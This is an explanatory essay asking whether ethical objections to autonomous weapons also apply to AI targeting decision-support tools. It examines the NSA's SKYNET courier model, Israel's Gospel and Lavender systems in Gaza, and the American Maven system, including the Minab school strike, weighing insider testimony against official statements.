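# Do AI targeting decision-support tools raise the same ethical objections as autonomous weapons?

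## How targeting tools differ from autonomous weapons, and what the three objections say

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. An AI targeting decision-support tool, or targeting tool for short, is software that collects, ranks or recommends possible targets for people to decide on. For example, a drone that searches a road for tanks and dives on whatever matches its stored profile is an autonomous weapon. A program that uses phone records to list suspected fighters for an officer to accept or reject is a targeting tool.

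Philosophers have raised three main objections to autonomous weapons. They argue that handing a machine the decision to kill wrongs the person it kills, that nobody can fairly be held responsible for the machine's wrongful killings, and that machines cannot make the moral judgments that killing in war requires. Armed forces now also use software that recommends people and buildings to attack, and a human approves the attacks. The objections were developed for autonomous weapons, and it is not obvious whether they also apply to this software.

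### From weapons to recommendation software

Militaries used computers to support decisions before the debate over autonomous weapons began. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates decision-support systems to the 1970s, when they relied on complex decision trees. With machine learning, developers have since moved from writing rules by hand to extracting patterns from large amounts of data.

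The public debate was nonetheless about weapons. The main diplomatic forum, a group of government experts that meets in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, deals with lethal autonomous weapons, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, pressed for a ban on them. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, argue that this focus overshadowed other military uses of AI that may be more influential than autonomy in weapons. They also distrust the word "support" because it presupposes that the software strengthens the human role, when in many cases the software seems to weaken it.

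Project Maven, which the US Department of Defense began in 2017 to identify objects in drone footage, was an early and much-discussed case of AI decision support. From 2023, reports from Gaza about two Israeli systems, Gospel and Lavender, moved recommendation software to the centre of the debate, and the American use of Maven in the 2026 war with Iran has kept it there. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for the UN General Assembly-mandated exchanges held in Geneva that June, warns that armed forces are adopting AI faster than they can test it, so that the battlefield has become a testing ground.

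### Where each system acts in an attack

Militaries divide an attack into different steps. The US Air Force uses six, which it calls the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, condenses several published doctrines into four phases: setting goals, identifying targets and drawing up lists, executing the mission, and assessing the result. To compare targeting tools with autonomous weapons, it helps to divide the middle of the process further, into nomination, checking and approval. Nomination is the step at which a person or object is first identified as a possible target. Approval is the step at which an authorised person decides that forces may attack a nominated target. The value of that approval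 depends on the checking done between the two steps.

| Step | Targeting tool | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting intelligence | Combines images, intercepted calls, phone records and other data; flags what looks relevant | No part |
| Nomination | Scores, ranks and proposes particular people or objects | No part; people choose a type of target in advance |
| Checking | Can supply further evidence or an estimate of harm to civilians | Compares sensor readings with a stored profile, after launch |
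| Approval | No part; a person decides on the particular target | No part; a commander approves the weapon's use, often without knowing which particular targets it will find |
| Strike | Can track the target or suggest a munition; people order the attack | Selects the particular target and attacks it |
| Assessment | Can estimate the damage | No part |

The table describes typical cases, and real systems cover fewer of these steps or divide them differently. It does show a difference in when people decide. People who use an autonomous weapon make a general decision beforehand, such as "armoured vehicles, in this valley, tonight", and the weapon turns it into an attack on one particular vehicle. People who use a targeting tool receive a specific suggestion and decide for themselves whether to act on it. Blanchard and Bruun describe autonomous weapons as executing targeting decisions and support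 tools as facilitating them.

A targeting tool can matter as much as an autonomous weapon. The weapon acts only during a mission, but the tool can be used at every stage from the first sorting of intelligence to the count of the damage. By ranking some people above others, it also affects whom analysts look at in the first place. Influence is how far the tool's output changes who or what is attacked, compared with what people would have chosen without it.

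A false positive, meaning a person or object that a system wrongly marks as a legitimate target, also leads to harm differently in the two cases. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a farmer for a soldier, it attacks the farmer unless something stops it. If a targeting tool makes the same mistake, the farmer is harmed only if a person accepts the output and acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun therefore argue that the safeguards for autonomous weapons lie mostly in limits on the weapon's targets, area and time of operation, and in the means to stop it. For tools, they argue, protection depends entirely on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard a wrong recommendation.

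The same system can be a targeting tool in one mode and an autonomous weapon in another. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a target the system has detected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages on its own. The parts of an autonomous weapon also don't need to be in one machine. Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, describes a computer that uses pictures from a surveillance drone to direct a strike by a different weapon elsewhere, with no human intervening. He counts the whole arrangement as an autonomous weapon.

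As that example shows, targeting tools and autonomous weapons differ little in hardware, and only the human decision separates them. Connecting a tool's target list to armed drones and removing the person in between would produce an autonomous weapon.

### How a scoring tool makes a list

Many targeting tools do simpler work than nominating people as targets, such as finding vehicles in satellite images or putting reports from several sensors on one map. The tools that raise the hardest questions score people or buildings by how closely they resemble known targets.

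Such a tool starts with data about many people or buildings. The data may include people's phone records, movements and contacts, or a building's location, images of it and who comes and goes. Programmers turn the data into features, which are measurable quantities such as the number of phone masts a handset connects to in a week. To find people to target, they take a set of people whom intelligence officers already believe to be fighters and use an algorithm to find the combinations of features that separate them from everybody else. The resulting model gives every person in the data a score. Someone sets a threshold, and everybody above it goes on the list.

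The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), for example, reproduces slides from June 2012 in which US National Security Agency (NSA) analysts explained how they searched for al-Qaeda couriers in Pakistan. They had records for about 55 million phone identities, with 80 features for each, and knew of seven couriers. To test a model, they trained it on six of the couriers and checked whether it could pick out the seventh from 100,000 randomly chosen phones, repeating this for each courier. In their best first result, with the threshold set so that the model missed half of the couriers, it falsely flagged 0.18% of the other phones, or 18 in every 10,000.

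Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist* calculated that a false alarm rate of 0.18% across all 55 million phones would produce about 99,000 false alarms. The analysts then added training cases by searching old intelligence reports for the word "courier" and keeping the phone numbers with interesting travel patterns. This lowered the rate to 0.008%, which would still wrongly flag about 4,400 phones. Both rates are weakly supported, because the analysts had only seven couriers to test on and assumed that the random phones belonged to innocent people.

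They also ranked all 55 million by score. Of the 500 highest scores, 21 belonged to phones that the agency was already monitoring, which the analysts took as a sign that the method was working. They thought the highest-scoring person who had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore was a man who worked for the broadcaster Al Jazeera. The same slide gives him a number in an American terrorism database, so the analysts did not regard the result as a plain mistake. But a reporter who covers militant groups will travel much as their couriers do, and a model that uses only phone records cannot tell the two apart. Nothing in the slides shows that anybody died because of a score. SC Magazine's *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people* cautioned against inferring that people had, as some coverage had encouraged readers to do.

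The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a territory has 1,000,000 adults, of whom 5,000 are fighters and 995,000 are civilians, and a tool scores all of them. With a strict threshold, it lists 60% of the fighters and 0.2% of the civilians. If its users lower the threshold to find more fighters, it also wrongly lists a larger share of the civilians.

| Threshold (invented figures) | Fighters listed | Civilians listed | Whole list | Civilians as share of list |
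|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: lists 60% of fighters, 0.2% of civilians | 3,000 | 1,990 | 4,990 | 40% |
| Looser: lists 80% of fighters, 1% of civilians | 4,000 | 9,950 | 13,950 | 71% |
| Loosest: lists 90% of fighters, 3% of civilians | 4,500 | 29,850 | 34,350 | 87% |

Loosening the threshold adds 1,000 fighters and 7,960 civilians to the list. The population has 199 civilians for every fighter, so a small share of the civilians outnumbers a large share of the fighters. If *p* is the share of fighters in the population, and the tool lists a share *t* of the fighters and a share *f* of the civilians, then the share of people on the list who are fighters is *tp* / (*tp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). When *p* is very small, most people on the list are fighters only if *f* is even smaller.

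Anyone who quotes an error rate for such a tool therefore has to say which one. At the looser threshold, the tool wrongly lists 1% of civilians, but 71% of the names on its list are wrong. An officer who hears "one per cent error" could mistakenly think that only one name in a hundred on the list is wrong.

People choose the threshold, and they may consider more than accuracy when they do. A commander who wants more targets can lower it without changing the software. Users can also work without a threshold and take the top 500 or 5,000 scores, as the NSA analysts did when they inspected their highest scores.

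Even a perfect score would not settle whether an attack is lawful, because it measures resemblance to the training cases, which is not the test under the law of armed conflict. Under guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross, which Asaro discusses in detail, a civilian loses protection by joining in the fighting only if their act meets three requirements: it must be likely to cause harm of a certain gravity, cause that harm directly, and be designed to do so in support of one side against the other. Phone records may be relevant to these requirements without showing whether they are met.

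The people who receive the list often cannot find out why a name is on it either. A model that combines dozens of features may produce a reliable score without a reason that a person could weigh. This is opacity, the inability of users or those affected to learn why a system gave a particular output.

### The three objections

The best-known version of the responsibility objection comes from *Killer Robots* (Sparrow 2007). Sparrow imagined an aircraft, controlled by an artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers could not predict the act, the commanding officer did not control it, and punishing a machine makes no sense, so a court could not fairly try anyone. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires that someone can answer for the deaths in it. A responsibility gap is a wrongful killing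 for which no person can fairly be held responsible.

The dignity objection is that being selected or killed by a machine wrongs the victim, even if the target is lawful. Asaro gave it an early foundation. He argued from the rights to life and due process that people and states have a duty not to delegate the decision to kill to an automated process, however well it performs, and that a human must consider the legitimacy of lethal force "in each and every case".

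The judgment objection comes from *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, 2015). According to *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), a summary on the philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions, the objection has two parts. The first is that nobody can reduce moral judgment to a list of rules, so a programmed machine cannot exercise it. The second is that even a machine that chose its targets better than soldiers do would not be acting for the right moral reasons, which just war theory requires of those who kill.

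### When an objection transfers

Wood and colleagues point out that a critique of one type of military AI does not always carry over to another, because systems that look alike can differ in the respect the critique depends on. The literature often discusses targeting decision-support tools and autonomous weapons separately without comment. Reichberg and Syse (2024), in *Ethical analysis of AI-based systems for military use*, discuss recommendation systems under headings such as information overload, misclassification and automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking). They survey the ethical arguments for and against deployment under the heading of autonomous weapons.

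An objection to autonomous weapons also applies to targeting tools if its premises are true of them. Targeting tools here are software whose output a human must approve before anyone attacks. General unease about machines and killing is not enough to show that an objection applies to both, and neither is the fact that both use AI.

By that test, all three objections seem at first to fail against targeting tools. Sparrow's argument applies only to killings that no person controlled, but here an officer approved the killing. Asaro's applies only when people have handed over the decision, and here they have kept it. The judgment objection applies only to killings with no moral judgment behind them, and the officer can exercise that judgment. Armed forces give roughly this answer when they insist on a "human in the loop", meaning a person who takes part in every decision to use force.

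Asaro and Sparrow both anticipated the reply that human approval resolves their objections. Asaro calls a human in the loop necessary but not sufficient. He argues that a poorly trained person who has to verify each target in a list streamed to a screen, then press a button, may be "no better than an automaton". For the approval to count, the person must have enough time to deliberate, suitable training, good information, and real accountability for the outcome. Sparrow accepts that human approval would avoid his problem in the short to medium term. But he thinks a version of it would return wherever people rely crucially on what an AI tells them, as when a fighter pilot's display labels an approaching aircraft as friend or foe.

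So whether the premises hold for a targeting tool depends largely on what approvers do. In the invented example, the looser threshold puts 4,000 fighters and 9,950 civilians on the list. Two teams could review that list with the same software, the same threshold and the same rule that a human must approve, and both could approve every fighter. If one team examines each name closely and rejects nine in ten of the civilians, it approves 995 civilians for attack. If the other is in a hurry and rejects one in ten, it approves 8,955.

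Close examination also takes a lot of time. At an hour per name, the list would take 13,950 hours, roughly a year's work for seven people. A lower threshold therefore adds civilians to the list and, unless the army adds staff, leaves less time per name to identify them.

How carefully a team checks a tool's recommendations and how much the tool influences whom the team attacks need separate evidence, because neither can be inferred from the other. A team might approve recommendations almost blindly and still attack nearly the same people as before, if the tool only repeats what its analysts would have found. The careful team might reject every civilian, but the tool's list could still determine which fighters die, since the team never looks at the 1,000 fighters missing from it. The dignity objection may have some force against the careful team, if how a person came under consideration matters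 morally. It is harder to see how a responsibility gap could arise in that team's case.

Approvers' awareness of what they are doing matters too. Many people work on a target list, each handling a small part of it from a desk that is often far from the strike. Even with plenty of time and good information, an approver may suffer from moral distance, a weakened awareness of the victim or of their own part in the killing.

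Determining whether the three objections apply to targeting tools requires evidence about how long approvers spend on a recommendation, what they can see, how often they reject one, and whom they would have attacked without the software. The definition of a targeting tool can't settle the question because it requires only that a person make the decision.

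## What insiders and the Israeli military say about Gospel and Lavender

Most of the public evidence about people who approve a targeting tool's recommendations comes from the war in Gaza. Since November 2023, Israeli intelligence officers have told journalists how the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) used two such tools, Gospel and Lavender. The IDF rejects much of what they said.

The insiders spoke anonymously to +972 Magazine, which Israeli and Palestinian journalists run together, and its Hebrew partner site, Local Call. *‘A mass assassination factory’*, published on 30 November 2023, draws on interviews with seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community, some of whom described earlier wars in Gaza. Yuval Abraham's *‘Lavender’* (2024), published on 3 April, draws on the accounts of six intelligence officers who had all served in the current war. The 2023 article describes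 Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which mainly proposes buildings as targets, while Lavender marks people.

### Gospel

According to the sources, Gospel processes more data than tens of thousands of intelligence officers could and recommends bombing targets in real time. These include the homes of people the army suspects of belonging to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The sources said that senior Hamas leaders go into tunnels when a war starts, and that the tool made it possible to find and attack the homes of relatively junior members.

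A person looked at each target before an attack, but a former intelligence officer said this did not have to take long. Another officer had worked in the Targets Administrative Division, a unit the army created in 2019 to produce targets faster with AI. This officer said staff followed a checklist, had no time to examine a target in depth, and understood that their superiors judged them by the number of targets they produced. Neither source said how long a review took or how often reviewers rejected a target.

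Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military, told the news outlet Ynet in 2023 that "this machine" produced 100 new targets a day during the war of May 2021, and that in the past the army had at times produced 50 a year in Gaza. He may have used "this machine" to mean the whole division, which he described as hundreds of officers and soldiers working with AI. If so, his comparison doesn't show how much of the increase came from the software.

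The rate of attacks also rose. The totals below are those that +972 gives for five operations, and the daily rates follow from them.

| Israeli operation in Gaza | Targets attacked | Days | Targets per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| 2012 | about 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
| 2014 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 51 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| 2023, first 35 days | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |

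Intelligence sources said that the air force ran out of militarily valuable targets within weeks in 2014 and 2021 but not in 2023, and they gave Gospel as one reason. Commanders had also changed other things. The sources said the army now accepted many more civilian deaths. Half of the targets in the first five days of the war (1,329 of 2,687) were what the army calls "power targets", such as tower blocks and public buildings. Several sources said it attacked these mainly to put pressure on Hamas through the population.

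At 100 a day, Gospel would have supplied 3,500 new targets in 35 days, less than a quarter of the 15,000. The tool may have become faster after 2021, and the army already had files on most potential targets in Gaza. These totals therefore don't show how many attacks began with a Gospel recommendation.

### Lavender

As the officers describe it, Lavender is a scoring tool like the one the NSA used to search for al-Qaeda couriers. It processed data on Gaza's whole population of more than two million and, in Fortune's (2024) summary of the reporting, rated each person from 1 to 100 for the likelihood that they were a militant. The developers trained it on data about known members of the armed groups. One of Abraham's sources said they also used data about employees of the Hamas-run internal security ministry, whom the source did not consider militants. A model trained this way will tend to give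 high scores to other people who communicate as ministry employees do.

The army treated everyone above a threshold as a suspected fighter, and at its peak the list contained 37,000 people. One officer said the total kept changing because it depended on how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative. With a broad definition, he said, the tool began to flag police officers and civil defence workers. McKernan and Davies (2024), in *'The Machine Did It Coldly'*, also reported the 37,000 figure in the Guardian. But +972 had shared its sources' accounts with the newspaper, so the Guardian report doesn't independently confirm +972's.

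According to Abraham's sources, about two weeks into the war staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender had correctly identified a link to Hamas in 90% of cases. The army then gave officers general approval to use the lists, without requiring them to find out why the tool had marked someone or to look at the underlying intelligence. One officer reported normally spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, only to make sure the target was a man. The officers said the armed groups have no women in their military wings, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake. This check could not catch a man whom the tool had wrongly marked.

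One person spending 20 seconds on each name could go through 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. At an hour each, the list would take 18 people a year. The 20-second figure comes from one officer, and others may have taken longer.

The reported error rate of 10% is the share of names on the list that were wrong. If it held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people had no real link to Hamas. But the army could move the threshold or redefine an operative, so a sample from one week may be a poor guide to the next. The staff checked for links to Hamas, which was the wrong test, or at least too broad. Hamas governed Gaza as well as fighting from it, and a person could have links to it without being a fighter. The sources said the tool had also marked relatives of militants, people who shared a militant's name, and people using a phone that had once belonged to one.

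To locate the people on the list, the army then used several tracking programs, including one called "Where's Daddy?", which alerted officers when a marked person entered the family home. The officers said the air force usually attacked at night, while the family was there, and one said it bombed homes "as a first option" because they were easier to hit. Sometimes the target was not in the house, because nobody had checked again just before the strike. "Where's Daddy?" affects where and when an attack happens, and so which other people die in it, though it does not nominate targets or approve attacks.

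Two of the officers said that in the first weeks the army allowed them to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for every junior member whom Lavender had marked, and that on several occasions it authorised killing more than 100 for a senior commander. A security official who had worked on earlier operations told +972 Magazine that commanders in those operations did not always approve an attack on a house where they expected five civilian deaths. Commanders set these limits without any input from the software.

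The officers' accounts differ on how well the army could predict these deaths. Sources in the 2023 article said the army knew roughly how many civilians an attack on a home would kill, and that the target file included the number. Sources in the 2024 article said software produced the estimates and often miscounted the people in a house. Both accounts could be true if the estimates officers received were unreliable.

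### The military's replies

The IDF told the Guardian in April 2024 that it did not use an AI system that "identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". It said Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army could attack. It also denied having any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

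The IDF (2024) describes three human decisions in a longer account published in June of that year and last updated on 19 October 2026. A trained analyst identifies the target, an authorised intelligence officer approves the identification, and an operational commander, who is not an intelligence officer, decides whether to strike. The commander has to weigh the expected military advantage against the expected civilian harm for each strike separately.

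The military describes the two tools differently. It says that Gospel combines data from separate sources and "suggests" physical objects that are more likely to have a military link, and that an analyst must then independently test the basis for the suggestion. The military therefore accepts that Gospel helps nominate targets.

It calls Lavender a "general-purpose database" that organises and connects existing intelligence about members of armed groups, and it doesn't mention suggestions, rankings or scores. It says that the database is regularly updated and its data verified, but it doesn't explain who or what determines that a person belongs in it. Even if the description is accurate, it may not answer the moral objections.

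The Israeli military used to describe Gospel more boldly. On 2 November 2023, the IDF spokesperson said the tool allowed the army to use "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace". That December, the military said it was using AI to select many targets in real time, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). It now says that its tools cannot "select or generate targets on their own". These statements are compatible if "produce" always included the work of analysts, but the military's emphasis has moved from the software's speed to human control.

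The denial about Lavender has changed too. The military's longer account omits its earlier statement that it uses no AI to identify terrorists or predict who is one. Instead, the military denies that its tools choose targets autonomously and says that analysts are not allowed to rely on them alone. Both claims could be true even if a tool scored every adult in Gaza. The military has not withdrawn its earlier denial, and may have left it out only because it was answering a broader set of reports.

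### Rules and practice

Much of the disagreement arises because the IDF mainly describes what its procedures require, while the officers describe what people did during particular weeks. An army can require analysts to examine each suggestion independently even if, in practice, they spend 20 seconds on each name.

The military says that it reviews and updates its targeting procedure as needed, and that the regulations "in force" do not let technology identify targets in place of humans. That text dates from June 2024 and was updated in October 2026, so it does not establish what the procedure required in October 2023.

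The accounts still conflict in part, because the officers also reported orders. They said the army gave general approval to adopt Lavender's lists, which would have been a rule, at least for a time. A source in the 2023 article described a directive called "Collateral Damage 5", which allowed officers to attack every target with five or fewer expected civilian deaths. The military says it never assesses harm to civilians by category. A limit of five would be compatible with that if officers still had to assess each strike within it, but the source described meeting the limit as enough to act.

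In its April reply, the military said that its legal policy on who counts as a lawful target had not changed during the war, but the officers' main claim is about how many civilians the army would accept killing and how junior a target could be. Senior officers did acknowledge some changes in practice. Omer Tishler, chief of staff of the air force, told reporters in 2023 that it no longer fired small warning shots at roofs "where there is an enemy".

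| Point | Officers' account | Military's account | Where this leaves the point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gospel puts forward objects | It recommends buildings to bomb | It suggests objects for analysts to examine | Both accept that it proposes objects |
| Lavender holds data on suspected members of armed groups | Yes | Yes | Both accept this |
| A person acts before each strike | Yes, often briefly | Yes, at several stages | Both accept this |
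| Lavender predicts who is a militant | It gives each person a score | Denied in April 2024; the longer account does not mention scores | Denied, with no technical records from either side |
| A place on Lavender's list is enough | In effect yes, for men, in the early weeks | No, analysts need other grounds | Denied |
| Permitted civilian deaths | Up to 15 or 20 for a junior member | A separate assessment for every strike | Fixed allowances denied |
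| Attacks on people at home | The usual method, with "Where's Daddy?" | No policy of killing tens of thousands at home | Policy denied; neither statement mentions the tool |
| Time per check | About 20 seconds, from one officer | No figure | No records from either side |
| Errors | About 10% of names | Tools reduce errors; no figure | No published test |
| Rejected recommendations | No figure | No figure | Unknown |

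Neither the insiders nor the Israeli military has published a log that follows a name from Lavender's list to a decision. Such records would show how long each reviewer had a file open, what the file contained and how many names reviewers removed. Documents about other Israeli tools have come to light. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined material that the army had apparently put online by mistake, including personal data about Gaza's residents. Its study also covers a tool that uses phone-mast data to monitor evacuations.

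Abraham described his methods further in +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, a podcast from late 2025. He said he needs at least three sources for a claim that rests only on testimony, and often has four or five. He also said that some of his sources feel guilty about what they saw, while others are proud of their work and see nothing wrong with it. That makes it less likely that everyone he interviewed was trying to damage the army. Interviews can last up to six hours, he said, and he does not publish most of what people tell him.

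Israeli law requires +972 to submit articles about security to a military censor, who can delete passages. The law also forbids the magazine to reveal where the censor has done so. Readers therefore see an account that both the reporter and the censor have cut. The censor's permission to publish does not mean the army agrees with the article.

The independent accounts of several officers who worked in the same system are good evidence that some units approved Lavender's names with very little checking. They can't establish how common this was, because the officers chose to speak, readers don't know which units they served in, and outsiders can't question them. The official statements are good evidence of the rules the military says it follows and the claims it is prepared to deny in public. The military had access to records that the journalists lacked, but it also had a strong interest in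 defending itself against accusations of war crimes, and it released no data that would let others check whether officers followed the rules.

Abraham said in the podcast that the New York Times had since confirmed part of the officers' account, the permission to kill up to 20 civilians in an attack on a junior member. He also said that, apart from the limit on civilian deaths, checking the target's sex remained the only supervision for "many, many months". That is longer than the early weeks described in his 2024 article, which is the safer source on how long the practice lasted because he wrote it closer to the events.

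Abraham also investigated an internal Israeli intelligence database, which implied that 83% of the people killed in Gaza were civilians. That figure covers all the dead, so it doesn't show how many died because Lavender had marked somebody, or how many the army would have killed anyway under the same permissive limits. Abraham argues that the army could not have marked tens of thousands of people without AI, because at the start of the war it did not know who most of Hamas's members were. If he is right, Lavender greatly influenced whom the army attacked, even when an officer checked the name carefully.

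## What strike records and investigations show about the American Maven system

Most of what outsiders know about Gospel and Lavender comes from officers who used them. Evidence about Maven, the American military's main targeting tool, comes from product demonstrations, outside monitors' strike counts, and leaks from a Pentagon inquiry into a missile strike that killed more than 150 people at an Iranian school. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes involved AI, so outsiders can more easily find out what Maven can do than what it did in a particular attack.

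### What Maven does

Project Maven now includes several AI systems. The best known is the Maven Smart System, a software platform that the data company Palantir supplies to the Pentagon. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes how people use it.

The platform puts intelligence from many sources on one map. In 2024, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources. Computer-vision models search satellite images and drone video and draw yellow boxes around potential targets. Analysts are responsible for confirming these labels. When a user selects a detected target, the software ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could attack it, and the user can compare the time, distance and fuel each would need. The user can then order the strike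 and watch the result in the same program. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that staff used to do this by moving detections by hand between eight or nine systems.

Maven therefore plays a part in almost every step of an attack, but a person still approves the strike. Its computer vision looks for visible objects such as vehicles, whereas Lavender, according to the Israeli officers, scores people.

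Palantir has also connected Maven to Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic. Analysts can ask it questions in ordinary language and have it summarise documents. A former technology chief for Maven told the journalist Katrina Manson, author of *Project Maven* (2026), that language models can also find patterns across thousands of detections. Anthropic allowed Claude's use in this targeting system, but its terms ruled out fully autonomous lethal weapons. When the Pentagon demanded in 2026 that Anthropic drop that restriction, the company refused, and the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk".

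The main published measure of Maven's benefits is speed. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting unit that had more than 2,000 staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but this comparison measures how much work a team gets through, not how many of its targets are correct.

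According to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The models have probably improved since then. These figures also cover only object recognition, and correctly identifying a truck doesn't establish whether its driver is a fighter.

### The first days of the war on Iran

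The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. CSIS writes that in the first 24 hours American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, ten times what had been possible before the system existed. The news site The Decoder, in *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, cites earlier reports that Claude, inside Maven, "suggested" about 1,000 targets that day. The New York Times (2026), however, reported in March that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest.

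Maven's influence on the strikes depends partly on whether it nominated the targets. A planner could take a site from a list that analysts had compiled years earlier and use Maven only to choose a weapon. That would count as a strike with Maven's help, although people had nominated the target. If Maven found the site in new satellite images, the software nominated it. The 1,000 targets may include both kinds, and the total doesn't show how many there were of each. Maven could also influence the strikes without nominating any targets, by changing the order in which planners considered the sites on their list. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon used Maven to identify top-priority targets.

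The number of strikes doesn't show how carefully people checked them. At an hour per target, 1,000 targets would take 125 people one eight-hour day, and thousands of people work on American target lists. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who then led the agency that runs part of Maven, said the system could make 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour, "choosing and dismissing" targets. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, quotes his remark in its investigation *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). That would be less than four seconds per decision if one person made them all, but he didn't say how many people would share the work.

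There are other reasons to doubt the human review of targets, which still needs staff who know how to question a target file, however fast the software is. According to The Decoder, The Wall Street Journal reported that more than 3,000 targets were hit in the first days and warned that human review was underfunded. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who was Project Maven's founding director, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

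### The school in Minab

One of the first strikes of the war hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The school stood in a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and American records still listed the school building as a naval facility.

According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder, an American analyst had noticed in 2019 that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool. But the tool was not connected to the official database the military uses to develop targets. That database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years behind schedule. People reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry. The New York Times reported that the military was using seven-year-old images. It attributed the neglect to the priorities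 of the Defense Intelligence Agency, which oversees the database and had concentrated on Iran's missiles and on China and North Korea, never making Iran's navy a top priority.

Other information about the school was easy to find. Later satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. The target software may also have displayed warnings. In July, three sources told CNN that officials had, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, although the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts about it (summarised in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). The sources said that ignoring the warnings contributed directly to the strike.

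Under American doctrine, a military commander decides whether to strike a target and must distinguish civilian objects from military ones. A separate, optional process called target vetting tests the intelligence behind a target. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it remains unclear whether anyone requested vetting for this target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign.

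Just Security's legal analysis of the attack, *When Intelligence Fails*, reports that three missiles hit the compound in rapid succession on the morning of 28 February, while between 170 and 264 pupils, most of them girls aged 7 to 12, were at the school. It puts the death toll at 165 or more. Other counts range from about 150 to 175, and Bloomberg counted at least 123 children among the dead.

President Trump publicly blamed Iran for the Minab school strike, but by 11 March American newspapers had reported that a preliminary Pentagon investigation found the United States at fault. A US official and a person familiar with the targeting confirmed to the Washington Post that the investigation pointed to the US military (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The Pentagon then gave the inquiry to a general from outside Central Command. Lawmakers said that the general submitted a first version in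 April and that Central Command had held it since, according to CNN's report in Egypt Independent. In July, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Bloomberg reported that the report had been almost finished for months, but that advisers to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had told staff not to expect publication before the midterm elections on 3 November, according to *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026).

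### Explanations of the Minab strike

Because the Pentagon has withheld the inquiry, explanations of the strike rely largely on anonymous people, who disagree about how much Maven contributed.

In March, former officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign told Semafor that human analysts were to blame (Albergotti 2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). They reasoned that the compound would have been a "deliberate" target, meaning one that planners select in advance, and probably came from a list that the military had built up over decades. The military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, and this one was fixed and familiar. They said analysts had overlooked the evidence of a school or failed to enter it in the database. If this account is right, people both nominated the site and failed to remove it.

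*Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, by the legal scholar Crootof (2026), places the Minab strike in a series of American errors. In 2015, American forces attacked a medical facility in Afghanistan and killed at least 42 people. In 2021, a strike there killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after the military misidentified them. Because American forces have long made such mistakes, a bad strike during a war in which the military used Maven isn't enough reason to blame Maven.

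Albergotti's sources even argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because software could have compared old and new images of the site or searched the internet. That is true only if somebody gives the software this task. A program that takes a building's status from an outdated database will repeat the database's error. Reviewers could have asked for a computer comparison of the images, as they commonly did when they noticed an anomaly, but a reviewer who saw only the old information had little reason to notice one.

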